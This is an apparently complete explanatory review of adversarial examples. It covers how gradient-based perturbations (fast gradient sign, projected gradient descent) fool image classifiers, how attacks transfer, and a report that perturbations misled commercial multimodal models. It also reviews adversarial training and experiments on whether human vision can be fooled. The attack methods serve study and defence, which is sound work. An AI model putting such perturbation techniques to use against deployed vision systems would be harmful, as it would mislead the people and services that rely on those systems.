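# Whether human vision has adversarial examples, and what people do when unsure of an image

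## How image classifiers are fooled and how human recognition is tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, by deliberate search, so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. The best-known cases are photographs. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) describe a neural network that correctly labels a picture of an elephant. After a program slightly changes the pixel values, the network labels the picture a clock, with high confidence. They add that a person might well dismiss the change as an imaging artefact.

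The fact that people still see an elephant doesn't show that human vision lacks the weakness, because the picture was altered specifically to fool the network. The program could compute how to change each pixel to bring the network closer to a wrong answer. Nobody can compute that for a human brain, so nobody has run the same search against a person. People may be safe from small changes of this kind, or there may be some that would fool them but that nobody has been able to look for directly.

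### Searching for a perturbation

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour picture 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 of them, three per pixel. The network passes these numbers through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps, and outputs a probability for each label. During training, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The algorithm computes how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

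An attacker uses the same method on the pixel values and keeps the weights fixed. The attacker computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each pixel value moved a little, then follows it to make a change to the image called the perturbation.

Suppose a classifier labels images made of four grey pixels. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "clock" if the sum is above zero and "elephant" if it is below.

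| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | |
| Original image | 120 | 124 | 118 | 126 | −12 (elephant) |
| Perturbation | +4 | −4 | +4 | −4 | +16 |
| Perturbed image | 124 | 120 | 122 | 122 | +4 (clock) |

No pixel has changed by more than 4 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, but the classifier's answer has changed from elephant to clock because all four changes push the sum in the same direction. Random changes of the same size rarely do this, since only one of the 16 ways to choose a plus or a minus for each pixel changes the answer.

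The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation the attacker may use, as measured by a chosen norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, here 4. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, here √(16 + 16 + 16 + 16) = 8. Adding 8 to only the first pixel also gives an L2 norm of 8, but its L∞ norm is 8, so an L∞ budget of 4 rules it out. It would also fail, because the sum only reaches −4. An L∞ budget therefore lets the attacker change every pixel a little, while an L2 budget also allows a large change in one place if the changes elsewhere are smaller. Both norms are convenient stand-ins for what people notice, not measures of it, and a budget that hides a change in one picture may leave it visible in another.

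Papers often put pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to 8 of the 255 steps. A colour picture 32 pixels on a side has 3,072 values. An L2 budget of 0.5 on the same scale allows a change of about 2.3 steps to every value, or of 127 steps to just one.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered the effect in deep networks and named adversarial examples. They chose a wrong label in advance and searched for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that would produce it. The search succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied. They made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label every picture in one set of photographs "ostrich", with an average distortion of under two steps out of 255. On handwritten digits, random noise heavy enough to make the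 digits hardly readable still left a network right about half the time, whereas perturbations roughly one sixteenth as strong reduced the accuracy of the networks they targeted to zero.

Why should such tiny changes suffice? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, answered with a longer version of the four-pixel sum. If an image has n values, the weights have average size m, and each value moves by ε in the helpful direction, the sum changes by ε·m·n. The L∞ norm stays at ε however large the picture is, but the effect grows with the number of pixels. The effect of random changes grows far more slowly, since most of them cancel. Deep networks are not simple sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like sums over short distances for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method takes one step:

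perturbation = ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels)

With ε at a quarter of the full pixel range, this one step caused a network to misclassify 89.4% of images of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. People can still read the digits easily at that ε.

The gradient in a deep network changes as the image changes, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute it each time. After each step, this method, called projected gradient descent, clips any pixel change that exceeds the budget. An untargeted attack raises the loss on the correct label and accepts any wrong answer, while a targeted attack raises the probability of one chosen wrong label. The two are equivalent when there are only two labels, but with a thousand, a targeted perturbation is the more informative test. A network could give a wrong answer simply because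 the picture has got worse, but it is unlikely to choose a particular wrong label, such as "clock", by accident.

### Transfer

A perturbation made to fool one network often fools another, which makes it possible to test whether such perturbations also fool people. Szegedy and colleagues altered images of digits to fool each of several classifiers, then tested the images on the other classifiers. Between 2% and 87% of the images fooled the second classifier, depending on the pair. For one pair of similar networks the share was 20%, while stronger random noise caused no errors. Some perturbations also fooled networks trained on entirely separate images, so they work at least partly because of something that different networks learn in common.

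Adversarial perturbations still transfer between models in practice. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) report in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* that subtle perturbations, made with open models and without querying the commercial ones, misled GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in up to 93% of attempts.

Researchers cannot compute gradients through a brain, but they can make a perturbation using a neural network and show the perturbed image to a person. If the image also fools the person, that is evidence that people and the network share a sensitivity. Failure to fool the person is weaker evidence that they don't, because an attack made for one system may not suit another.

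### Adversarial training, and where robustness stands

The main defence is to train the network on adversarial images. An early form of this, tested by Goodfellow and colleagues, cut the error rate on their one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or higher. When the defended network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

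Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the idea in the form that most later work follows. Write θ for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for a perturbation and L for the loss. Training then looks for the weights that solve

min over θ of the average, over images, of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

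The inner part searches for the worst perturbation within the budget, as an attacker would. The outer part adjusts the weights so that even this perturbation does little harm. In practice, the program runs projected gradient descent on each batch of training pictures and then trains on the results. The guarantee would be complete if the inner search always found the true worst case, but nobody can promise that it does. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and got nearly the same loss every time, which suggests that attacks of this type would not find much worse perturbations.

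Networks are usually scored by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which an attack finds no perturbation within the budget that changes the label. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that any measured value is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, since someone may find a better attack. This caution applies even more to people, because the available attacks on them are much weaker.

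With the defence, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, against their strongest attacks at an L∞ budget of 8/255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs a standard set of four attacks, listed a best result of 73.71% in April 2026. The network with that result gets 93.68% on unaltered pictures. A standard network, trained only on ordinary pictures, gets 94.78% on unaltered pictures and 0% under attack.

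Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) describe the record-holding classifier in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% as computing power increases, and that reaching that level with their methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors then in use. Part of the remaining 10% may not be classifier error, because some attacked pictures no longer match their original label even when people judge them.

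For ImageNet, whose photographs fall into a thousand categories, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's best network is 78.80% accurate on clean pictures and 62.12% accurate under attack with a budget half as large. Across the survey's 186 networks, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean pictures by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 points, depending on the dataset and budget, compared with standard networks of the same or a similar design. Scale does help. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) used a much larger training set and beat the earlier ImageNet record for L∞ attacks by 11.4 points.

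Salvatore and colleagues propose one explanation for why the problem has lasted. They sampled images that a network confidently assigns to a category and estimated in how many independent directions those images vary. They estimated about 3,060 directions out of a possible 3,072 for a standard network, compared with about 10 for photographs of a CIFAR-10 category. Nearly any picture is therefore close to one that the standard network would confidently classify as a cat. For the most robust networks, the figure was about 250. The evidence is a correlation across 18 networks, supported by a simplified geometric model, and it does not show what would reduce the figure to 10.

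### Measuring recognition in people

A network outputs a probability for every label, whereas a person has to press a button, and what that press means depends on how the task is designed.

Most of the experiments use forced choice, in which participants must pick one of the offered answers and can't say "don't know". This gives a fixed chance level, the score expected from guessing alone, which is 50% with two answers and 10% with ten. Scores therefore combine recognition with guessing. With two answers, a participant who recognises half the pictures and guesses on the rest scores 75% on average. Participants also can't report seeing anything that isn't among the offered answers. If a perturbation aimed at "cat" makes people choose "cat" more often for a picture of a dog, they may be seeing something catlike. Veerabadran and colleagues note that the perturbation may instead have only made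 the picture look less like a dog.

People move their eyes about three times a second, so a picture that disappears within about a fifth of a second allows only one glance. The visual system keeps processing the picture after it disappears, so experimenters immediately show a mask, a high-contrast pattern in the same place, to disrupt that processing. Masks make recognition harder, though it is less certain exactly which stages of processing they interrupt. Short, masked presentations produce errors on pictures that people would otherwise get right almost every time, which lets experimenters measure whether a perturbation increases those errors. The results apply to a brief glance and may not hold when participants have unlimited time to look again at whatever seemed odd.

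Recognition also depends on where the picture falls on the retina. Vision is sharpest at the fovea, the centre of the retina, which covers about two degrees of the visual field, roughly a thumb's width at arm's length. Outside it, acuity drops and neighbouring shapes make each other harder to recognise. Experimenters control this by having participants fix their eyes on a mark and showing the picture either there (central viewing) or off to one side (peripheral viewing). Standard image classifiers process the whole picture at one resolution, so they are not quite comparable to a person who sees part of it in peripheral vision.

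Some wrong answers are lapses, which happen when a participant blinks, loses concentration or hits the wrong key, and so answers without regard to the image. If there are two possible answers, someone who recognises every picture but lapses on 4% of trials will score about 98%, because half the lapses will be right by chance. An error rate of 2% may therefore include no mistakes of vision, which makes rare failures of vision hard to detect.

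In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) checked for inattentive participants. Each participant judged 168 pictures, choosing between two labels with no time limit and marking each choice as certain, hesitating or guessing. The researchers mixed in five unambiguous photographs that an attentive person should get right, and repeated 30 of the earlier pictures at the end. They excluded 4 of their 64 participants based on a combination of errors on the easy photographs, inconsistent answers to the repeats, responses faster than one second and long runs of the same answer.

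Some later experiments record from the brain directly. Signals from the retina pass through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex at the back of the head, where neurons respond to simple features such as edges at particular locations. The signals then travel forward through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, the late stage of the primate visual pathway whose activity best predicts which object an animal or a person will report. Many neurons there respond to a particular kind of object, such as a face, over a range of positions and sizes.

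## What would count as an adversarial example for a human

An adversarial example has to produce a wrong answer. Researchers testing a network judge its answer by looking at the picture themselves. If it still looks like an elephant, "clock" is an error. When they test a person, they would be using human vision to judge human vision, so they need another way to define the right answer. There are at least four ways to do this, and they can lead to different answers for the same picture.

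### Four standards of correctness

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered a photograph of a spider so that networks would label it a snake. They showed it to people for about a fifteenth of a second, and many answered "snake". With no time limit, people generally still recognise the original animal in such pictures. Should the answer "snake" count as a mistake?

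Suppose the correct label for an image is whatever label humans would give it. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call the function that assigns these labels the "labelling oracle", O. In the broadest sense, an adversarial example for a classifier f is then an image x that someone has made so that f(x) ≠ O(x). If f is the human, f and O are the same function, so under this standard humans can't have adversarial examples, whatever experiments find. Elsayed and colleagues reject the standard for this reason. They give the analogy of judging whether a number is prime, which has a correct answer even if people in a hurry get it wrong.

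The standard can still identify some errors if "people" means other people. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of adversarially trained networks disagreed. A participant's choice matched the majority judgement of the other participants about 86% of the time, so participants were "wrong" by this standard on about one picture in seven. The majority can never be wrong by this standard, but there was little else to judge these pictures against, since a program had made them and there was no original photograph or real object to check.

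Elsayed and colleagues use the class of the original image instead. The photograph showed a spider before they altered it, so "snake" is an error. This standard is easy to apply, but it assumes the perturbation is too small to change what the picture shows, which stops being true as perturbations grow. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered pictures until the objects turned into coloured noise, while ensuring that one network kept its original answer with nearly full confidence. Judging by the original class would mark a person wrong for recognising nothing in the noise, and the network right.

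Doubts arise at much smaller budgets too. Bartoldson and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 picture labelled "horse" that people no longer call a horse after a perturbation of at most 8/255. They describe such pictures as fooling people, "showing brittleness in human visual perception", and also as invalid, because the original label no longer fits. These descriptions conflict, since people who reject a label that no longer fits have made no mistake. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) contains a similar informal observation that, at the same budget, perturbations that fooled a network quite often changed what people saw in the same way.

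In everyday life, the natural standard for whether someone has seen correctly is the real object in front of them. Someone who takes a garden hose for a snake is wrong because the object is a hose. This standard is harder to apply to a perturbed picture, which, as Elsayed and colleagues point out, is probably no longer a photograph of any real scene. One could reply that the original photograph was of a real object, such as a spider. Judging by that object gives the same verdict as judging by the original image's class, unless the photograph was mislabelled from the start.

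The last candidate is the same observer's judgement after unhurried viewing. "Snake" is an error if the person who said it would say "spider" after a longer look. This standard requires no outside authority and doesn't assume that the perturbation was harmless, and Elsayed and colleagues rely on it to argue that they fooled people without changing the true class. But it can't detect a mistake that survives a long look. In an untimed task, Veerabadran and colleagues found that participants confused cats and dogs in 13.5% of perturbed pictures, compared with 8.9% of control pictures. Those answers are all errors when judged against the original class, but this standard counts them as correct because participants gave them without time pressure.

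| Standard | Spider picture: people answer "snake" after a glance | Horse picture: people reject "horse" even with extra time |
|---|---|---|
| The label people give | Correct | Correct |
| The class of the original image | Wrong | Wrong |
| The real object | Wrong | Wrong |
| The same observer's unhurried judgement | Wrong | Correct |

The spider picture is the easier case, because the answer counts as an error under every standard except the one that rules out human error altogether. The other standards give different results for the horse picture, but the dispute is mostly about words. Everyone can agree that a fairly small change altered what people see and that the effect lasted. How small the change was and how clear the original had been matter more than whether we call this a fooled observer or a changed picture.

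A perturbation can also influence people without causing an error under any of these standards. In other experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two versions of the same picture side by side and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. Neither choice contradicts the original's class, so preferring the version that networks score as more catlike is a bias, not a misclassification.

### The strict definition and the crocodile conjecture

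Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, argue that people should face the same definition as networks. Take an image i with the correct label l, which the classifier f gets right, so that f(i) = l. An untargeted adversarial image is i + δ such that

f(i + δ) ≠ l and ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖ₚ is the size of the perturbation in the chosen norm. For a targeted image with chosen label t, the first condition becomes f(i + δ) = t.

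So far this describes a single image. When Wichmann and Geirhos apply it to people, they also require that the attack work from an arbitrary starting image to an arbitrary target. People are then susceptible only if

for every image i that they classify correctly, and every other label t, there is a δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and f(i + δ) = t.

The budget has to be small, since with a large one the attacker could replace the picture. The change can still be visible. Elsayed and colleagues note that requiring it to be invisible would again rule out human cases by definition, because changing what someone reports seeing means changing what they perceive.

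Wichmann and Geirhos illustrate the definition with a photograph of bananas. ResNet-50, a standard network, labels it a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile, depending on which perturbation they add. Each perturbation stays within an L∞ budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 steps out of 255, which is less than the 4 steps in the four-pixel example above. They believe that no perturbation within this budget would make a person classify the bananas as a crocodile, and they call this the crocodile conjecture. They add that, strictly speaking, nobody knows whether it is true.

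Their reason is that people recognise objects mainly by shape, which tiny perturbations can't change much. In an experiment they cite, participants saw pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People answered almost exclusively by shape, whereas the networks tended to answer by texture. This makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it, because the experiment shows which cue people follow when both are strong, while the conjecture covers every possible pattern of weak changes, including ones nobody has tried.

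They also describe a demonstration that would change their minds. Participants would look straight at a picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and choose between "banana" and "crocodile". The perturbation would have an L∞ budget of 0.01. These conditions exclude much of what they object to in the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, which used shorter exposures, pictures large enough to extend into peripheral vision, larger perturbations and pairs of similar categories such as cat and dog.

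Wichmann and Geirhos set no threshold for the share of "crocodile" answers. With two options to choose from, a convincing result would need to be well above 50% on the perturbed picture and close to zero on the original. Lapses produce a few "crocodile" answers anyway, and if the perturbation had only made the picture unrecognizable, participants would guess and choose "crocodile" about half the time.

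No number of failed attempts could prove the claim about the bananas, though one clear success would refute it. The budget lets each pixel value stay the same or change by one or two whole steps in either direction, which gives five options per value. A picture with 150,528 values therefore has about 5^150,528 possible perturbations, a number with more than 105,000 digits. An experimenter can show a person perhaps a few thousand of them, and has no gradient through the person's brain to help choose which.

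No one seems to have published an attempt at exactly this test. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) meets several of its conditions. Participants saw pictures at the centre of gaze for 200 milliseconds, and the changes to the pictures targeted categories chosen in advance. But the L2 budget was 30, whereas an L∞ budget of 0.01 allows an L2 change of at most 3.9 at that picture size.

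### Hard photographs, ambiguous images, illusions and camouflage

People misjudge many pictures that nobody would call adversarial in this sense, and each kind fails the definition in its own way.

Some photographs are hard to recognise, for instance because the object is tiny or seen from an odd angle. One collection of such photographs is called "Natural Adversarial Examples". Wichmann and Geirhos like the collection but not the name, because the pictures are unmodified, with no perturbation δ. If people misidentify a photograph, there may also be no easily recognised original to perturb.

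The duck-rabbit is an ambiguous image, meaning one that supports two or more readings about equally well. People can see it as a duck facing one way or a rabbit facing the other. The definition requires a single correct label l for the starting image, and the duck-rabbit has no such label, so someone who says "rabbit" has made no error.

A hybrid image combines the coarse light and dark areas of one picture with the fine detail of another. People see the detailed picture up close and the coarse one from across the room. Wichmann and Geirhos class hybrids as ambiguous. But if the detailed picture is treated as the original and the coarse pattern as the perturbation, hybrids fail the definition mainly because the coarse pattern is far larger than any budget under discussion.

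The Müller-Lyer illusion comes closer to an adversarial example. Two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has tails that point outwards. People correctly judge the plain lines equal, and adding these fins changes their answer but not the lengths. People can check the lengths with a ruler, but the lines still look unequal however long they look at them. However, the fins are conspicuous, and the error is about length rather than what the object is.

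Wichmann and Geirhos give a more general reason for excluding illusions, using the Kanizsa triangle and the Necker cube as examples. An illusion depends on a particular configuration of shapes or a particular viewing angle, so nobody can apply it to an arbitrary picture. If people did have adversarial examples, they say, those might count as a new kind of illusion, but no known illusion counts as an adversarial example. The Müller-Lyer fins have the same limitation, since adding them to a photograph of bananas wouldn't change how people see it. But the fins work on lines of many lengths and in many positions, so how general an illusion looks depends partly on which pictures are counted.

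Camouflage, unlike the other cases, involves a search against a visual system. Birds eat the moths they can see on tree bark, the remaining moths breed, and over many generations the moths come to look more like bark. People may all answer "bark", even after a long look, so that answer reliably counts as an error only when judged against the real object. But the moth isn't a slightly altered version of a picture that people had recognised correctly, and its camouflage works only against a matching background.

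### Does every picture have to be vulnerable?

These exclusions depend largely on generality, so it matters whether an adversarial example requires it. Wichmann and Geirhos say it does, since adversarial examples are a problem for networks precisely because attackers can find them for arbitrary images.

There is a good argument that one picture whose label changes after a tiny alteration is not enough to show that humans have adversarial examples. A series of pictures could turn a cat into a dog in a thousand tiny steps. Anyone forced to answer "cat" or "dog" must switch somewhere along the way, and at that point a tiny change alters the answer. Every classifier that sorts a continuous range of pictures into categories has borderline cases like this. If one were enough, humans would trivially have adversarial examples, and finding them would tell us nothing about vision.

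Elsayed and colleagues perturbed a photograph of a cat that already looked somewhat like a dog, and the result looks doglike even after a long look. They kept it out of their experiment and said their typical pictures did not fool people who had unlimited time. Wichmann and Geirhos set the picture aside as ambiguous, which seems right, because much of the resemblance was there before the perturbation.

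But requiring attacks to succeed on every image is too strict. The standard attacks on the best CIFAR-10 classifier on the RobustBench leaderboard succeed on only about 21% of the pictures it initially gets right. Everyone in the field says this network has adversarial examples, but under that requirement it would apparently have none.

It is more useful to make two changes to the requirement. The starting picture should be one that people recognise easily and agree about, which removes the borderline cats. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial images for the primate brain*, define adversarial images in this way, by the amount of change from an unambiguous original. Generality can then be a matter of degree:

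vulnerable share at ε = the fraction of clear pictures for which some perturbation of size ε or less changes the answer.

For a standard network, this share is close to 100% even at a small ε. The strong form of the crocodile conjecture is that for people it is zero at an L∞ budget of 0.01. A weaker form, that it is below 100%, would be true if even one clear picture were safe, which hardly anyone would dispute. An intermediate possibility is that some clear pictures are vulnerable but most are not. Any experiment on people gives only a lower bound on the share, since a better search might have found more vulnerable pictures. Gaziv and colleagues list as open the corresponding questions of whether every image has a nearby change that alters what people see, and whether such changes can make people see any category.

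### Changes that matter and go unseen

All of this concerns one kind of failure, in which the answer changes and shouldn't. A classifier can also fail by keeping its answer when the right answer has changed. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced this idea for networks, with a demonstration that the class-specific content of almost any image could change without changing the network's activations. Tramèr and colleagues give both failures parallel definitions. Starting from an image x that the classifier gets right, and a changed image x* with ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε:

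| | Classifier's answer | True label |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity error | changes: f(x*) ≠ f(x) | assumed to stay the same |
| Invariance error | stays the same: f(x*) = f(x) | changes: O(x*) ≠ O(x) |

They add that x* must still have a recognisable label, so wiping the picture out doesn't count.

In one study's main example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but some networks still answer "3". To check that such changes altered the digit, the researchers asked 40 people to label original and altered digits, and counted a change as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new label. When one researcher edited digits by hand, changing each pixel's brightness by up to 40% of the full range, 88% of the edits succeeded.

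They then tested a network whose designers had proved that, on at least 87% of test digits, it would keep the correct original label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof was sound, but the network kept the original labels even though the edits had turned the digits into different ones. Other defences had the same problem. When changes to a small number of pixels had given a digit a new label, an undefended network agreed with people 80% of the time, while the robust networks agreed between 27% and 58% of the time.

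This happens because a norm doesn't measure meaning. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, an L2 change of 19. Random noise with the same L2 norm, spread over the whole picture, is imperceptible. A network that ignores all changes of that size will miss the pineapple, while one that responds to all of them will react to harmless noise. Choosing a better ε doesn't solve this, and a perfect distance measure would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because if pictures of the same kind were always closer together than pictures of different kinds, one could correctly label any new picture by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

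Whether people can make invariance errors depends on the standard. They can't if O is whatever people say, but they can if the standard is the real object. For example, when a camouflaged moth lands on a tree trunk, an observer who doesn't see it still answers "no" to "is there an animal here?" The banana test would not detect errors like this, and someone who passed it might still miss a faint shadow on an X-ray that changes the correct diagnosis. To find these errors, an experimenter has to start with changes that alter the right answer and measure how often observers keep their old one.

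## What people get wrong in ordinary and degraded pictures

People mislabel ordinary photographs mostly because they don't know the categories. Someone with time to look rarely mistakes one familiar object for another. Such mistakes become common when pictures are degraded or shown only briefly, and different people then tend to get the same pictures wrong.

### Errors on ImageNet

The usual figure for human error on ImageNet, 5.1%, comes from one person. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), an annotator practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 more. The annotator could pick five of the thousand categories for each picture, and the answer counted as correct if any of the five matched the reference label. GoogLeNet, the winning network that year, got 6.8% of the same pictures wrong. A second annotator, who practised on only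 100 pictures, got 12.0% of 258 pictures wrong. About half of those errors came from overlooking the right category on the list.

A year later, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, reported the first network to beat the 5.1% figure, with an error of 4.94%. They warned that this did not make machine vision better than human vision in general. The first annotator's 76 errors show why:

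| Cause | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Could not tell similar breeds or species apart | 28 | 37% |
| Did not know the right category was on the list | 18 | 24% |
| Several objects in the picture, and no way to tell which one the label meant | 12 | 16% |
| Wrong reference label | about 5 | 7% |
| Too few example pictures of the category | 4 | 5% |
| Everything else | about 9 | 12% |

If every error in the last row was a misperception, the annotator misperceived 0.6% of the pictures. Some of the breed errors are arguably visual too, since the dogs were in clear view, but Russakovsky and colleagues expected experts to avoid many of them. Small or thin objects caused about 22 of GoogLeNet's errors and none of the annotator's.

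Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, did much more to remove the errors of ignorance. Five of the researchers trained for about two months, wrote a 400-page guide to the categories and consulted a dog show judge. They then gave one label to each of 2,000 pictures, half from ImageNet and half from a newer collection built in the same way. The team found that 18.2% of ImageNet pictures have more than one correct label (a photograph of a desk may also show a laptop and a mug), so they accepted any correct label.

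The five labellers scored between 91.9% and 97.3% on the ImageNet pictures, and between 97.0% and 99.1% on those whose main label was an inanimate object. All five mislabelled the same ten of the 2,000 pictures, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 networks in the comparison mislabelled the same 27 pictures, 19 of which showed objects. Only two pictures, both containing dogs, were mislabelled by every person and every network. On the newer collection, each labeller's accuracy changed by less than a percentage point, while the networks' accuracy fell by 5 to 8 points. According to *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), the best networks had overtaken the best of these labellers overall by 2022, though not on objects.

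Reference labels are a bigger problem than Russakovsky and colleagues' count of wrong labels suggests. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues collected new human labels for the same pictures and found that the original labels were no longer the best predictor of the new ones. A person's score against the original labels therefore partly measures how well they reproduce the first annotators' habits.

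### Familiar objects at a glance

Objects that everyone can name make a cleaner test of vision. In *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, Kul and Wills (2026) used ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Twenty-five participants saw 600 pictures, once for 50 milliseconds and once for 200, each time followed by a mask. They chose from ten categories and were right 86% of the time at 50 milliseconds and 92% at 200.

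In another experiment, participants typed a name instead of choosing one. Eight volunteers had already agreed on the name of every object. With no time limit, participants named 94% of the objects correctly in full photographs, and 96% when the experimenters cropped out most of the background. After 50 milliseconds of viewing, the figures fell to 71% and 83%.

Participants often called a helmet a ball, a mug, a bowl or a plate. They know what a helmet is, so this is misperception. Kul and Wills suggest that people mostly see overall shape and size at a glance, and that a kitchen in the background may lead someone to answer "mug". Most of these errors disappear with longer viewing. The 4% to 6% that remain probably include some odd word choices, since participants could type only one word. Some researchers rate a picture's difficulty by how long people need to identify it, as AIhub's *Image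 recognition accuracy an unseen challenge confounding today's AI* (2024) describes.

### Noise, blur and other distortions

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) measured how recognition fails as a picture gets worse. It reports twelve laboratory experiments with 82,880 trials, mostly with five or six participants each. In each trial, a picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and the participant clicked on one of 16 everyday categories, so guessing would score 6.25%. The distortions included random noise, blur, low contrast, rotation and a filter that keeps only fine detail. Most were tested at seven or eight strengths.

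People and three standard networks did about equally well on greyscale and false-colour pictures. People were slightly better at low contrast and much better with noise, blur and rotation. People's answers stayed spread fairly evenly over the 16 categories as the pictures got worse, but one network, ResNet-152, labelled almost everything "bottle" under strong noise.

Networks trained on a particular distortion beat people on that distortion, but the skill did not carry over to others. A network trained with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than chance on noise that shifts every pixel by a random amount, though the two look much alike to people. Most participants had presumably never seen many of these distortions before and coped anyway, so human robustness seems more general than anything these networks learned.

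In 2021 Geirhos and other researchers released *modelvshuman*, a dataset for comparing people with a wider range of networks. By then the gap between people and networks had narrowed. According to the blog Machine Learning for Science (2022), this was due more to large training sets than to training methods inspired by biology.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the human answers in that dataset. They cover 65 conditions, each a single distortion at a single strength, with four participants per condition. Accuracy was clearly different from accuracy on undistorted pictures in 58 conditions, and still above chance in 54. A blur setting and a noise setting have no common unit, so Xu and colleagues put every condition on one scale of difficulty for people:

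Δ = (mean accuracy with the distortion − mean accuracy without it) / standard deviation of accuracy without it

Accuracies were first converted to log-odds, because raw percentages bunch up near 100%. The conditions fell into four groups: some hardly affected recognition, some made it mildly difficult, some made it severely difficult, and some left people unable to recognise anything.

### Do people fail on the same pictures?

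Two observers who each get 10% of pictures wrong will both fail on about 1% by coincidence. Error consistency measures how far they agree about which pictures are hard, beyond what their accuracies predict. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, the expected agreement is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and with c_obs as the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong,

error consistency = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

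A value of 0 means no more overlap than coincidence would produce, and 1 means that the two always succeed and fail together. Russakovsky and colleagues' two annotators labelled 204 of the same pictures, which gives a small real example:

| | Second annotator right | Second annotator wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator right | 174 | 19 |
| First annotator wrong | 6 | 5 |

The accuracies are 193/204 (94.6%) and 180/204 (88.2%), so the agreement expected by chance is 84.1%. The observed agreement is 179/204, or 87.7%. Error consistency is therefore (0.877 − 0.841) / (1 − 0.841), or about 0.23. Both got five pictures wrong, compared with about one expected by chance, but two of those five had wrong reference labels. Excluding those two lowers error consistency to about 0.14, so a few pictures can change this measure substantially when errors are rare.

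The same formula gives about 0.30 for the first annotator and GoogLeNet, whose errors coincided on 30 of 1,500 pictures, when chance predicts five. So on ImageNet a person's errors overlapped with a network's at least as much as with another person's. This probably has more to do with the pictures than with vision, since cluttered scenes and wrong labels cause errors for people and networks alike, while the two annotators differed in how well they had learned the list of categories.

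Distorted pictures of familiar objects avoid most of these complications, and with them the order reverses. Xu and colleagues found higher error consistency between two people than between a person and a network for almost every network they tested. When the distortion was mild, error consistency between people was about the same for every type of distortion. They take this to mean that some pictures are nearly ambiguous from the start, and that a little damage of any kind makes them ambiguous. Under severe distortion, people's errors overlapped less and depended more on the observer, except at low contrast, where people still agreed closely about which pictures were too hard.

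People also tend to agree with each other on stranger pictures. Reznik and colleagues generated images designed to make pairs of adversarially trained networks disagree. When choosing between two labels for these images, two participants picked the same one 81.3% of the time. Seventeen other adversarially trained networks matched a participant's choice only 67.3% of the time. Unlike error consistency, these percentages do not correct for chance agreement.

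### Which wrong answer people give

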